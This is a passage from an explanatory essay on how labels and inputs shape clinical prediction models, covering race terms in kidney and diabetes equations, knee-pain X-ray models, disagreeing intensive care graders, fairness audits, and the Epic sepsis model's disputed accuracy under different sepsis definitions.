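The corrections are easiest to defend if the old equation was wrong about Black patients, and Obayemi and colleagues write as though it was. Studies that measured GFR directly are less favorable to the new equation. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR slightly in Black people and overestimate it slightly in others. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two attempts to estimate GFR without race. Inker and colleagues' refitted equation sorted patients into disease stages about as well as before, with a modest bias. Hsu and colleagues found that dropping race made the estimates clearly worse, even after they accounted for other factors that affect creatinine.

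So the old multiplier corrected a real average difference among the people in those studies. That does not show that muscle caused the difference, or that the correction suited any given patient. Everyone recorded as Black got the same 15.9% adjustment, whatever their build or ancestry.

Coots and colleagues make the strongest case for the old approach. They point out that doctors also use eGFR to diagnose disease and choose drugs, so an estimate that runs low may get some Black patients onto the transplant list sooner while exposing others to treatment they don't need. They argue that policymakers who want to give Black patients more of the available kidneys should do so openly in the allocation rules. This is a good argument against using a biased estimate to fix an allocation problem, but a weaker one for the race term, because there is another way to get an accurate estimate. Equations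 based on cystatin C, a different substance in the blood, are about equally accurate whatever the patient's recorded race.

Outside kidney disease there is often no such substitute. Coots and colleagues trained two simple models of diabetes risk on about 18,000 people in a national health survey, one using age and body mass index, and the other also using race. The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Using it with a screening threshold of 1.5% would leave some Asian people without a blood test they should have, and send some White people for one they could skip.

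The best reply also comes from the same experiment, in which about 94% of people got the same recommendation from both models. Those whose recommendation changed were mostly close to the threshold, where the benefit of a test roughly equals its burden, so a wrong decision does them little harm. The researchers roughly calculated that adding race improved the overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%. They accept that such a gain has to outweigh the harms of using race, including stigma and the impression that racial groups differ by nature.

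That reply does not apply to the transplant list. A screening threshold is supposed to be set where the patient has little to lose either way, but the cutoff of 20 determines when a patient starts to accrue waiting time. A patient at 21.5 is close to the cutoff and can still lose a year or more of priority.

A race term may also reflect unequal access to care. Coots and colleagues discuss a heart failure score that rates Black patients as less likely to die in hospital, because they died less often in the data used to build it. One possible reason is that Black patients had more trouble getting specialist cardiology care, so those who got it may have been healthier or better connected. If so, the score treats a barrier to care as a sign of good health, and using it at a hospital that serves mainly poor patients could do harm.

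A newer set of heart risk equations, PREVENT, leaves out race and uses a measure of deprivation in the patient's postal area. Its developers report that the predictions fit Black patients adequately. Switching to PREVENT would make about 17 million American adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and would affect Black adults more than White adults. But the older equations overestimated risk for every group, so many of those people may not have needed the drugs.

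A growing number of American medical specialties and institutions have dropped race terms from their clinical tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Health systems have adopted the race-free 2021 kidney equation unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026). The European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation but ignores its race term.

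### Knee X-rays and the patient's own account

Disputes over expert grades can also involve race. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from an X-ray on a scale from 0 to 4, based on signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, from stress for example. Another is that the knee has a problem the grade doesn't measure.

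A model trained to reproduce the grades could never tell these apart, because it would learn to miss whatever radiologists miss. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues instead used patients' reported pain as the label, training a neural network to predict it from the X-ray (*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, 2021). They then checked how much the racial gap in pain shrank when they compared patients with the same severity, measured first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's score.

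The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%. If Black patients' pain scores were 10 points worse on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same network score. The network did similarly well at explaining the extra pain of patients with low incomes or less education. Its advantage depended on training with a diverse set of patients.

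Since the network saw only the image, the result suggests much of the unexplained pain has a visible source in the knee. This could affect treatment, because surgeons consider severity when they decide who gets a knee replacement. The 43% is probably an upper limit on how much of the gap the knee explains. If an X-ray carries any trace of a patient's race, a network could close part of the gap by recognising who is Black, without finding more damage.

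Reported pain is also a human judgment, and for some purposes it would be the wrong label. A company testing a drug that protects cartilage needs to know the condition of the cartilage. But someone deciding who should have an operation to relieve pain has good reason to start from the pain patients report.

### Eleven consultants and sixty records

The knee study concerns what a grading scale leaves out, but experts can also disagree about how to apply a scale. A model then depends on whose grades its developers used. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* with 11 consultants (senior doctors) from the intensive care unit of a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant graded the same 60 records for how ill the patient was, from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record was an hourly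 snapshot of six facts, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation.

The study measures agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors agree on 60% of records and would agree on 35% by chance, kappa is (0.60 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or 0.38. The study found about the same value on the Glasgow records (0.383), which researchers usually call "fair". Similar values aren't unusual in medicine. The paper cites 0.34 for pathologists judging certain breast lesions and 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression.

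The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Average agreement between pairs of models was 0.255, and the worst pair did no better than chance. Such disagreement can arise from consultants' different grading habits. For example, one consultant gave an E to six of the 60 patients and a C to two, while another gave an E to one and a C to 22. A model could learn either consultant's habits fairly well, so neither was grading at random, but the two models' agreement on the Bern patients was only 0.27.

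A hospital that bought one of these models would be getting one doctor's idea of severe illness.

The study's accuracy figures need more careful interpretation than its agreement figures. The Swiss data had no A to E grades, so the researchers counted A as correct if the patient left intensive care alive within the hour and E as correct if the patient died within the hour. One consultant's model classified 337 of 1,300 survivors and 229 of 1,300 deaths correctly. These scores are low partly because the consultant had graded how stable patients were, which is a different question. A stable patient can stay another day, and many new arrivals are severely unstable but survive. Even without this mismatch, the models would have performed poorly with only 60 training records.

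### What a majority vote decides

When experts disagree about a patient's grade, researchers usually use the most common grade as the label. Suppose 11 consultants grade one patient on a scale from A ("relatively stable") to E (the most serious), and four choose A, one chooses C, three choose D and three choose E. The label would be A, although six of the 11 chose one of the two most serious grades. Using the median grade would make the label D, and using the most serious grade, for safety, would make it E. Each rule is defensible, but they would produce different labels and therefore different models.

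In the Glasgow study, a model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the Swiss records, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the vote included only consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438. The researchers recommend checking how well a model can learn each expert's grades before combining them.

This check is useful for finding experts who apply their own rules inconsistently, but it can't identify which experts are right. A consultant who graded every patient B would be perfectly learnable, and a doctor who weighs the six facts subtly might fail, especially with so few records to learn from. The smaller vote's advantage also shrank in another test, which used five hours of readings per patient and a more lenient rule for turning grades into outcomes.

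The rule for turning grades into outcomes also had a large effect when the researchers examined whether one "super expert" could settle disputes. The records were anonymous, so they could not tell who was most senior. Instead, they tested whether the most learnable consultants also produced the most accurate models. The correlation was 0.64 with a strict rule but −0.51 with the lenient one, under which more learnable consultants tended to produce less accurate models.

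Training can help experts agree. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that people judging wound images agreed more when they had substantial relevant education, training and self-confidence. But radiologists who all learned the same knee scale could agree perfectly and still miss the same source of pain.

### Which groups an audit compares

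A fairness audit checks whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients, and someone has to choose the groups. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 healthcare studies from 2020 to 2024 that had made this choice. Ninety percent used demographic groups, nearly all protected by law, with sex and race the most common. Only 14% used clinical groups, such as patients with a particular disease, and 5% used institutional ones, such as the hospital or the make of scanner. None looked at disability, which is also legally protected. The studies came from a search of one database for the phrase "bias mitigation", so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field.

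Researchers define even familiar racial groups in different ways. The paper cites a count showing that 60 papers from a leading fairness conference used 14 different schemes for racial categories, none of which matched the US census. It also cites evidence that small changes in how researchers define the groups can double the measured disparity.

A model can pass a demographic audit and still perform poorly for a medically important group. Mahamadou and colleagues describe an FDA-cleared breast cancer screening system that performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age, but worse for certain groups defined by their images or the pathology of their disease.

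The researchers talked to 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care to find groups the usual approach might miss, and identified 11. One tool predicts when a repeat blood test will probably show no change, so that doctors can skip it. A clinician worried about patients who had recently bled and were restarting blood thinners, because a doctor would want to keep checking them even if their results had been steady for days. A second tool screens electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for a rare thickening of the heart muscle. A developer warned that some patterns that suggest the disease in a White patient can be normal in a young Black athlete. An audit by race alone could easily miss this, because young athletes would be a small part of the Black group.

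The third tool predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Patients and a clinician raised the problem of limited English, which none of the 73 studies had examined. Someone who can't read the discharge instructions may take the wrong medicine and return to hospital. This would look like any other readmission in the data, and the hospital might respond with more medical care when the patient needed an interpreter.

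Most of these groups are informed guesses. The study does not show that the tools fail these people, apart from a developer's remark that earlier versions of the readmission tool had done worse for some patients, including those with diabetes or mental illness. Checking would often be hard, partly because the groups can be small. Suppose a hospital tests the readmission tool on 5,000 patients, 100 of whom have limited English, and 15 of those return. If the tool catches nine of the 15, its success rate is 60%, against perhaps 70% for everyone else, but catching two more would put the group ahead. Hospitals also don't reliably record things like unstable housing or the language a patient needs for instructions, so the tools can't be tested for some groups.

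## Deciding who counts as a sepsis case

The Glasgow consultants disagreed about individual patients, but with sepsis, the official rules for who has it already differ. A computer can apply any of these rules to every patient in a hospital, and each rule gives a different list of cases.

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to official figures in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and studies cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) link each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality.

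Sepsis-3, a 2016 expert consensus, defined sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". No laboratory test measures whether a response is dysregulated. Doctors can see a fever, a fast pulse or failing kidneys, but other illnesses cause these too. The consensus experts acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *Sepsis Definitions*, that no clinical or laboratory features "uniquely identify a septic patient". Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan physician who helped test Epic's sepsis model, told the university's IHPI that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards but often can't tell while it is unfolding.

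### Four rules and their purposes

No test definitively shows who has sepsis, so developers and researchers use a rule to label cases. The table gives the four common rules, with the onset times that Dutta and colleagues used for the last three.

| Definition | Made for | Who counts | When sepsis begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | Payment | Patients with a sepsis code on the bill | The code gives no time |
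| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | Suspected infection and a rise of 2 or more points on an organ failure score | First culture or antibiotic |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reports on hospital quality | Infection, two or more signs of inflammation, and organ dysfunction | When the signs of inflammation and the organ dysfunction are both present |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | Earliest of the three |

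Billing codes are the easiest way to identify sepsis cases, because every American hospital already has them. But *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* warns that they misclassify patients and that institutions code differently. The hospital in that study had an expert unit confirm every case as it happened, which should give better labels but takes far more staff time.

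*Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions* describes how the consensus group chose SOFA, the organ failure score in Sepsis-3. The group used data from 1.3 million patient encounters at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania, including 148,907 with a suspected infection. In intensive care, SOFA predicted death better than the older signs of inflammation did and as well as a more complicated score. So the group picked a rule that is good at finding infected patients who may die, which is not quite the same as finding those with sepsis. Machado, Assunção and colleagues (2016) explain in *Getting a consensus* that the new definition no longer required the signs of inflammation.

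SEP-1 still uses the SIRS criteria. *Sepsis in the burn patient* lists these as a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C, a heart rate above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and an abnormal white blood cell count. A healthy person who has just run upstairs can meet the heart rate and breathing criteria, so SEP-1 needs its other conditions to identify sepsis.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) created the Adult Sepsis Event definition to track sepsis rates over time. It requires sustained antibiotics because doctors often start them as a precaution and stop when they find another explanation. This requirement makes the count more specific, but nobody can apply the full definition on a patient's first day.

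In a hypothetical case, a patient's blood test at 8:00 shows failing kidneys. A doctor takes a blood culture at 10:00 and starts antibiotics at 11:00, and by 13:00 the patient has a fever and a fast pulse. Sepsis begins at 8:00 under the Adult Sepsis Event, at 10:00 under Sepsis-3 and at 13:00 under SEP-1. A model that raises an alert at 12:00 is therefore an hour early under SEP-1, two hours late under Sepsis-3 and four hours late under the Adult Sepsis Event. If the doctor stops the antibiotics the next day, the patient no longer counts as a case under the Adult Sepsis Event.

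### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic Systems supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic labeled an encounter as sepsis if it had a sepsis billing code, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The company told customers the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

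A team that included Singh published a much lower figure. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The team counted a patient as septic if the record met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis billing code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%, involved sepsis, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

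At a score of 6 or higher, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) was 33%. Its positive predictive value (the share of flagged hospitalizations that involved sepsis) was 12%, so staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every alert to look for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case.

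Singh disputed Epic's definition of sepsis, not its calculations. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Singh told University of Michigan IHPI, adding that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model had learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis and when, but clinicians miss some cases.

Epic's reply was mostly about how Michigan had set up the model. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the configuration "hypothetical" and said it left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases but not ward doctors and nurses.

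The alert threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed at least as many. Michigan's choice of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Version 1 had fixed coefficients, so a hospital could adjust the alerts but not retrain the model on its own patients.

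Epic had a better argument about the model's purpose. The company told TechTarget, in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that clinicians already recognise many septic patients, so the model should be judged by whether it finds the others. At Michigan it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. That rate is worthwhile only if helping one such patient justifies about 37 other assessments. Counting all 183 patients as helped also assumes that each alert would have come early enough and that a doctor would have acted on it.

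The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. Preventing deaths would matter more than any AUROC, but mortality figures also depend on who counts as a case. Suppose a hospital codes 100 patients as septic and 20 die. After it introduces an alert, staff look harder for sepsis and code another 50 patients with milder illness, one of whom dies. Mortality falls from 20% to 14%, even though the alert saved no one. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, which used billing codes and found 44% lower odds of death after a hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model.

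### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Onset is the easiest part to isolate, because Kamran and colleagues changed the timing but kept the same cases. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, under a definition much like the 2021 one. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87 when they used each patient's highest score from the whole stay. When they used only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, AUROC fell to 0.62, sensitivity fell from 79% to 38%, and PPV fell from 16% to 8%.

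That drop of 0.25 is larger than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results, which is 0.13 to 0.20. Timing may not explain the whole gap, because Epic counted onset from the clinician's intervention and so presumably did not include scores right up to discharge in its own test. But the experiment does show that an evaluator can get a result better than Epic's or as bad as Michigan's from the same model in the same hospital, without relabelling any patients.

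The effect of the case label is harder to measure. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) tested version 1 at five Colorado hospitals using billing codes and found an AUROC of 0.73. One of the researchers worked for Epic. Cull and colleagues, also using billing codes, found 0.83. Currey and Tarabichi found 0.77 in an emergency department using Sepsis-3. All three results are better than Michigan's, which fits Singh's explanation, but they come from different hospitals and kinds of patients. A billing code also has no time attached, so scores from late in a stay can count as predictions. In Colorado, the model reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn the first lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

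The Colorado study also shows how much PPV depends on the share of hospitalizations counted as sepsis. That share was 18%, and the study reported a PPV of 44%, compared with 12% at Michigan. Yet the model falsely flagged a similar share of patients without sepsis, about 19% in Colorado and 17% at Michigan. If only 7% of the Colorado hospitalizations had counted as sepsis, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, the PPV would have been about 20%. So most of the difference in PPV comes from how common sepsis was in the data. Sepsis was more common in the Colorado data partly because of the billing codes and perhaps partly because of the patients, since the study covered 15 selected units, including four intensive care units.

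Two teams that both use Sepsis-3 can still define onset differently. Dutta and colleagues date onset from the first culture or antibiotic, while Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, dated it from when the SOFA score rose by two points. In the two county emergency departments Ostermayer's team studied, version 1 of the Epic model gave a median warning of zero minutes.

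Differences between hospitals could also account for a gap of this size. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, cite a study of nine hospitals in which the AUROC of version 1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems. Patel and colleagues add that a model may fit its development data too closely or become outdated. Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input, which could make it look better in any test that includes scores calculated after treatment began.

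Patel and colleagues pooled the published results for version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). This interval doesn't overlap with Epic's range, so Michigan's result was not a fluke. But the 11 sites in the pool come from only three studies. Nine are from the nine-hospital study, and the other two are from the Michigan studies by Wong and Kamran, which overlap in time and probably share patients. The pool excludes the billing-code results from Colorado and from Cull and colleagues. Nearly all the variation between sites (99.7%) was not due to chance, so 0.65 is not a reliable estimate for any one hospital.

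None of these studies scored version 1 on the same patients under both Epic's definition and Michigan's. The timing of onset probably explains a large part of the 2021 gap, and the case label and the mix of patients may each have added to it. There is no good basis for estimating what percentage of the gap each one explains.

### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues came closer to running the missing experiment, but they used version 2 of the model and no billing codes. Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It is a different kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues studied it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, where staff trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, with Sepsis-3 as the label.

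From March to August 2024 the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers then labelled the same 198,494 encounters under three definitions of sepsis. The last two rows of the table use thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
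| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

SEP-1 had so few cases that at least 3,466 of the Sepsis-3 cases, or 59%, cannot have been SEP-1 cases. If the model flagged one of these patients in time, the alert counted as correct under Sepsis-3 but as a false alarm under SEP-1.

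The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1 but its highest precision-recall area on Sepsis-3. Precision and recall are other names for PPV and sensitivity. Lowering the alert threshold lets the model catch more cases but usually reduces its PPV. The precision-recall area is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, so it depends on how common cases are.

Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and falsely flags 10% of everyone else. If 2.9% of 100,000 encounters involve sepsis, the model finds 2,320 cases and raises 9,710 false alarms, for a PPV of 19%. If only 1.2% do, it finds 960 cases and raises 9,880 false alarms, for a PPV of 9%. The model ranks patients just as well in both situations, so the AUROC doesn't change.

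A model that scored patients at random would have a precision-recall area equal to the share of cases, which is 0.029 for Sepsis-3, 0.012 for SEP-1 and 0.020 for the Adult Sepsis Event. The Epic model's area was about 8 times this baseline for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event. Ranking the definitions by these ratios gives the same order as ranking them by AUROC. This rough comparison suggests that Sepsis-3 had the highest precision-recall area mainly because it had the most cases.

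Nurses and doctors still have to deal with each alert, so the low PPV adds to their workload. For Sepsis-3, the balanced threshold flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of cases, which meant assessing nearly nine encounters for each case caught. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

The AUROCs also flatter the model. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the sick. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event. The definitions even disagree about the people who went home. Sepsis-3 counted 374 of them as cases and the Adult Sepsis Event counted six, presumably because few people receive sustained antibiotics during one emergency visit. (Some of the 374 may have moved to another facility.)

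Training the model on Sepsis-3 gave that definition an advantage. The model learned which patients get a Sepsis-3 label, including any quirks of that rule, and its scores matched observed rates best under Sepsis-3. The study therefore can't show which definition makes sepsis easiest to predict. That would require training a separate model on each definition and testing every model on all three. More surprisingly, the AUROC was higher for SEP-1 than for Sepsis-3, possibly because SEP-1 onset comes later, when more of the patient's vital signs and blood results are already abnormal.

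Epic and Mass General Brigham got similar results for version 2 when both used the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, and a PPV of 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%. Mass General Brigham found an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20%. This gives some support to Singh's view that the definition was a large part of the earlier dispute, but doesn't prove it, because local training changed at the same time and results still vary by site. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported AUROCs for version 2 from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems.

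Hospitals will have trouble avoiding the mismatch, because officials judge them by different definitions from the one the model learns. American hospitals must report on SEP-1, and a proposed national measure of hospital mortality builds on the Adult Sepsis Event, which is under revision. At the balanced threshold, about 94% of the encounters the model flagged at Mass General Brigham were false alarms under the existing version of the Adult Sepsis Event.

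## Inputs that record clinicians' own judgment

A blood culture order is one of the criteria used to decide whether a patient counts as a sepsis case under Sepsis-3. The same order can be an input to a model that predicts sepsis. Doctors usually order a culture because they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses the order is partly predicting from the doctor's opinion. Its predictions may be accurate but come too late to help that doctor.

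### From a suspicion to a predictor

When a nurse or doctor notices something, such as a patient answering more slowly than an hour ago, they may never write it down. But their response is recorded when the nurse checks the patient's vital signs more often and the doctor orders a test and then perhaps an antibiotic. In the past records that developers use for training, patients with these entries have sepsis more often than other patients, so the model learns to give the entries weight. The next time a doctor places such an order, the patient's score goes up.

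The timing of a test can predict survival better than its result. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of white blood cell counts in which patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with an abnormal count. A clinician who orders blood work in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient.

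The table follows an invented patient. The model runs every 20 minutes, as version 1 of Epic's did, and raises an alert at a score of 6.

| Time | Event | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Patient arrives with a slightly fast pulse | 2 |
| 9:10 | Nurse finds the patient drowsy and starts checking vital signs every 15 minutes | 2 |
| 9:30 | Doctor suspects an infection and orders a lactate test and a blood culture | 3 |
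| 9:50 | Doctor orders an antibiotic | 5 |
| 10:00 | Model runs with all three orders in the record | 8 (alert) |
| 10:40 | Blood pressure falls and the patient meets the sepsis criteria | 8 |
| 11:15 | Doctor writes "suspected sepsis" in the notes | 8 |

The doctor had ordered the tests half an hour before this alert, but an ordinary evaluation would still count the alert as a success because it came 40 minutes before sepsis.

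### Version 1 before the first order

Kamran and colleagues tested how version 1 performs without this kind of help by cutting off each patient's scores at the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. They took such an order as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In a separate analysis, they cut off the scores when the patient met the sepsis criteria. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

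With the earlier cut-off, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.48), so the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Only 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about the same as the share among all patients (4.9%), and it flagged one in five sepsis cases.

The researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. A patient who never had sepsis or any of these orders could have days of scores, while one with sepsis might have only an hour or two before the first order. The highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, which could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model hadn't learned the opposite of the truth.

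The model also had less data early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria. To separate the effect of having less data from reliance on doctors, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

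Version 1 lost 0.15, and a model without doctors' orders among its inputs lost 0.09. As a rough estimate, more than half of version 1's drop might have happened even without those inputs, though the two models differ in other ways. The experiment is therefore better evidence that version 1 failed than of why it failed. At Michigan, version 1 could not identify sepsis patients before clinicians had started to act.

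The figure of 0.47 is now cited without its cut-off. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives it as the lowest of a range of validation results, the highest being 0.83. Those results come from different kinds of test, so they can't be compared directly.

### Version 2 and its built-in cut-off

Version 2 did much better on this kind of test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that moving the cut-off to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

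Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. It didn't fall when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order.

The first of these findings follows almost automatically from how the study defined onset. It set Sepsis-3 onset at the time of the first culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis had already left out most of the scores that came after those orders. Lactate isn't part of the onset rule, so a doctor can order it before onset. The researchers conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with a fall to 0.75.

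But the lactate result doesn't clearly show that version 2 relies on doctors either. The precision-recall area rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, which suggests the mix of patients had changed. If the analysis kept mainly people who had a lactate test, it would have dropped many of the healthier emergency patients. That alone could lower the AUROC and raise the precision-recall area, even if the model didn't use orders at all.

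Both studies also have a problem with the label. Their Sepsis-3 rules require a suspected infection, identified from cultures and antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody tested or treated therefore can't count as a case, and if version 2 flagged that patient, the alert would count as a false alarm. Early warning would help these patients most, but neither study can measure that benefit.

### Predicting from the hospital bill

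Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could perform with little except a record of what staff had done. They used 42.9 million hospital stays at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The model with the most inputs received demographic facts, details of the admission and the list of charges from the first calendar day. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 at night, that list covered only half an hour. The model had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. A charge showed that a patient had a troponin test, which doctors use to look for a heart attack, but not the result.

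The table compares its AUROCs with those of published models that used complete records from two hospitals.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The researchers conclude that models like these may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders. The comparison doesn't prove that, because two models can reach similar scores using different information, and the patients came from different hospitals. Charges for a monitored bed or a heart drug may also follow from a diagnosis that staff have already confirmed, rather than from suspicion alone.

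The result is most useful as a benchmark. If a developer's model predicts hospital deaths with an AUROC of 0.89, that figure alone is no reason to think the model provides information the staff didn't already have on the first day.

Relying on test orders can also produce misleading predictions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. A model that has learned from such orders may still rate the patient as high risk.

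### Why a valid timestamp doesn't settle it

Developers routinely check for leakage, where a model uses information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that this check misses three other problems.

| Problem | Example | Can timestamps reveal it? | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
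| Leakage | A discharge code feeds a prediction made on the first day | Yes | Use only what staff could see at the time |
| Judgment in the inputs | An unplanned lactate order raises the score | No | Find out why the entry exists, and test the model before such entries appear |
| Judgment in the label | The first antibiotic sets the time of onset | No | State what the label means, and use an independent reference for claims about the patient's current condition |
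| Treatment that changes the outcome | Early antibiotics prevent a death | No | State that predictions assume the care patients actually received |

The invented patient's antibiotic order entered the record at 9:50 and the model used it at 10:00, so there was no leakage. But the order exists only because the doctor suspected an infection, so the model won't have that input when no doctor suspects one.

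Yang and colleagues take this to its limit in a constructed example. A doctor always spots which patients will develop a disease, and a model raises an alert whenever it sees the doctor's resulting action. The model's AUROC is 1 and every alert comes before the disease, but none comes before the doctor's action. They separate the two kinds of warning like this:

warning before the event = warning before recognition + time from recognition to the event

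If the lactate order counts as recognition, the equation for the invented patient is 40 = −30 + 70. The model's alert came 30 minutes after the doctor ordered the lactate. It appears to give 40 minutes of warning only because the doctor placed that order 70 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

### Choosing a recognition proxy

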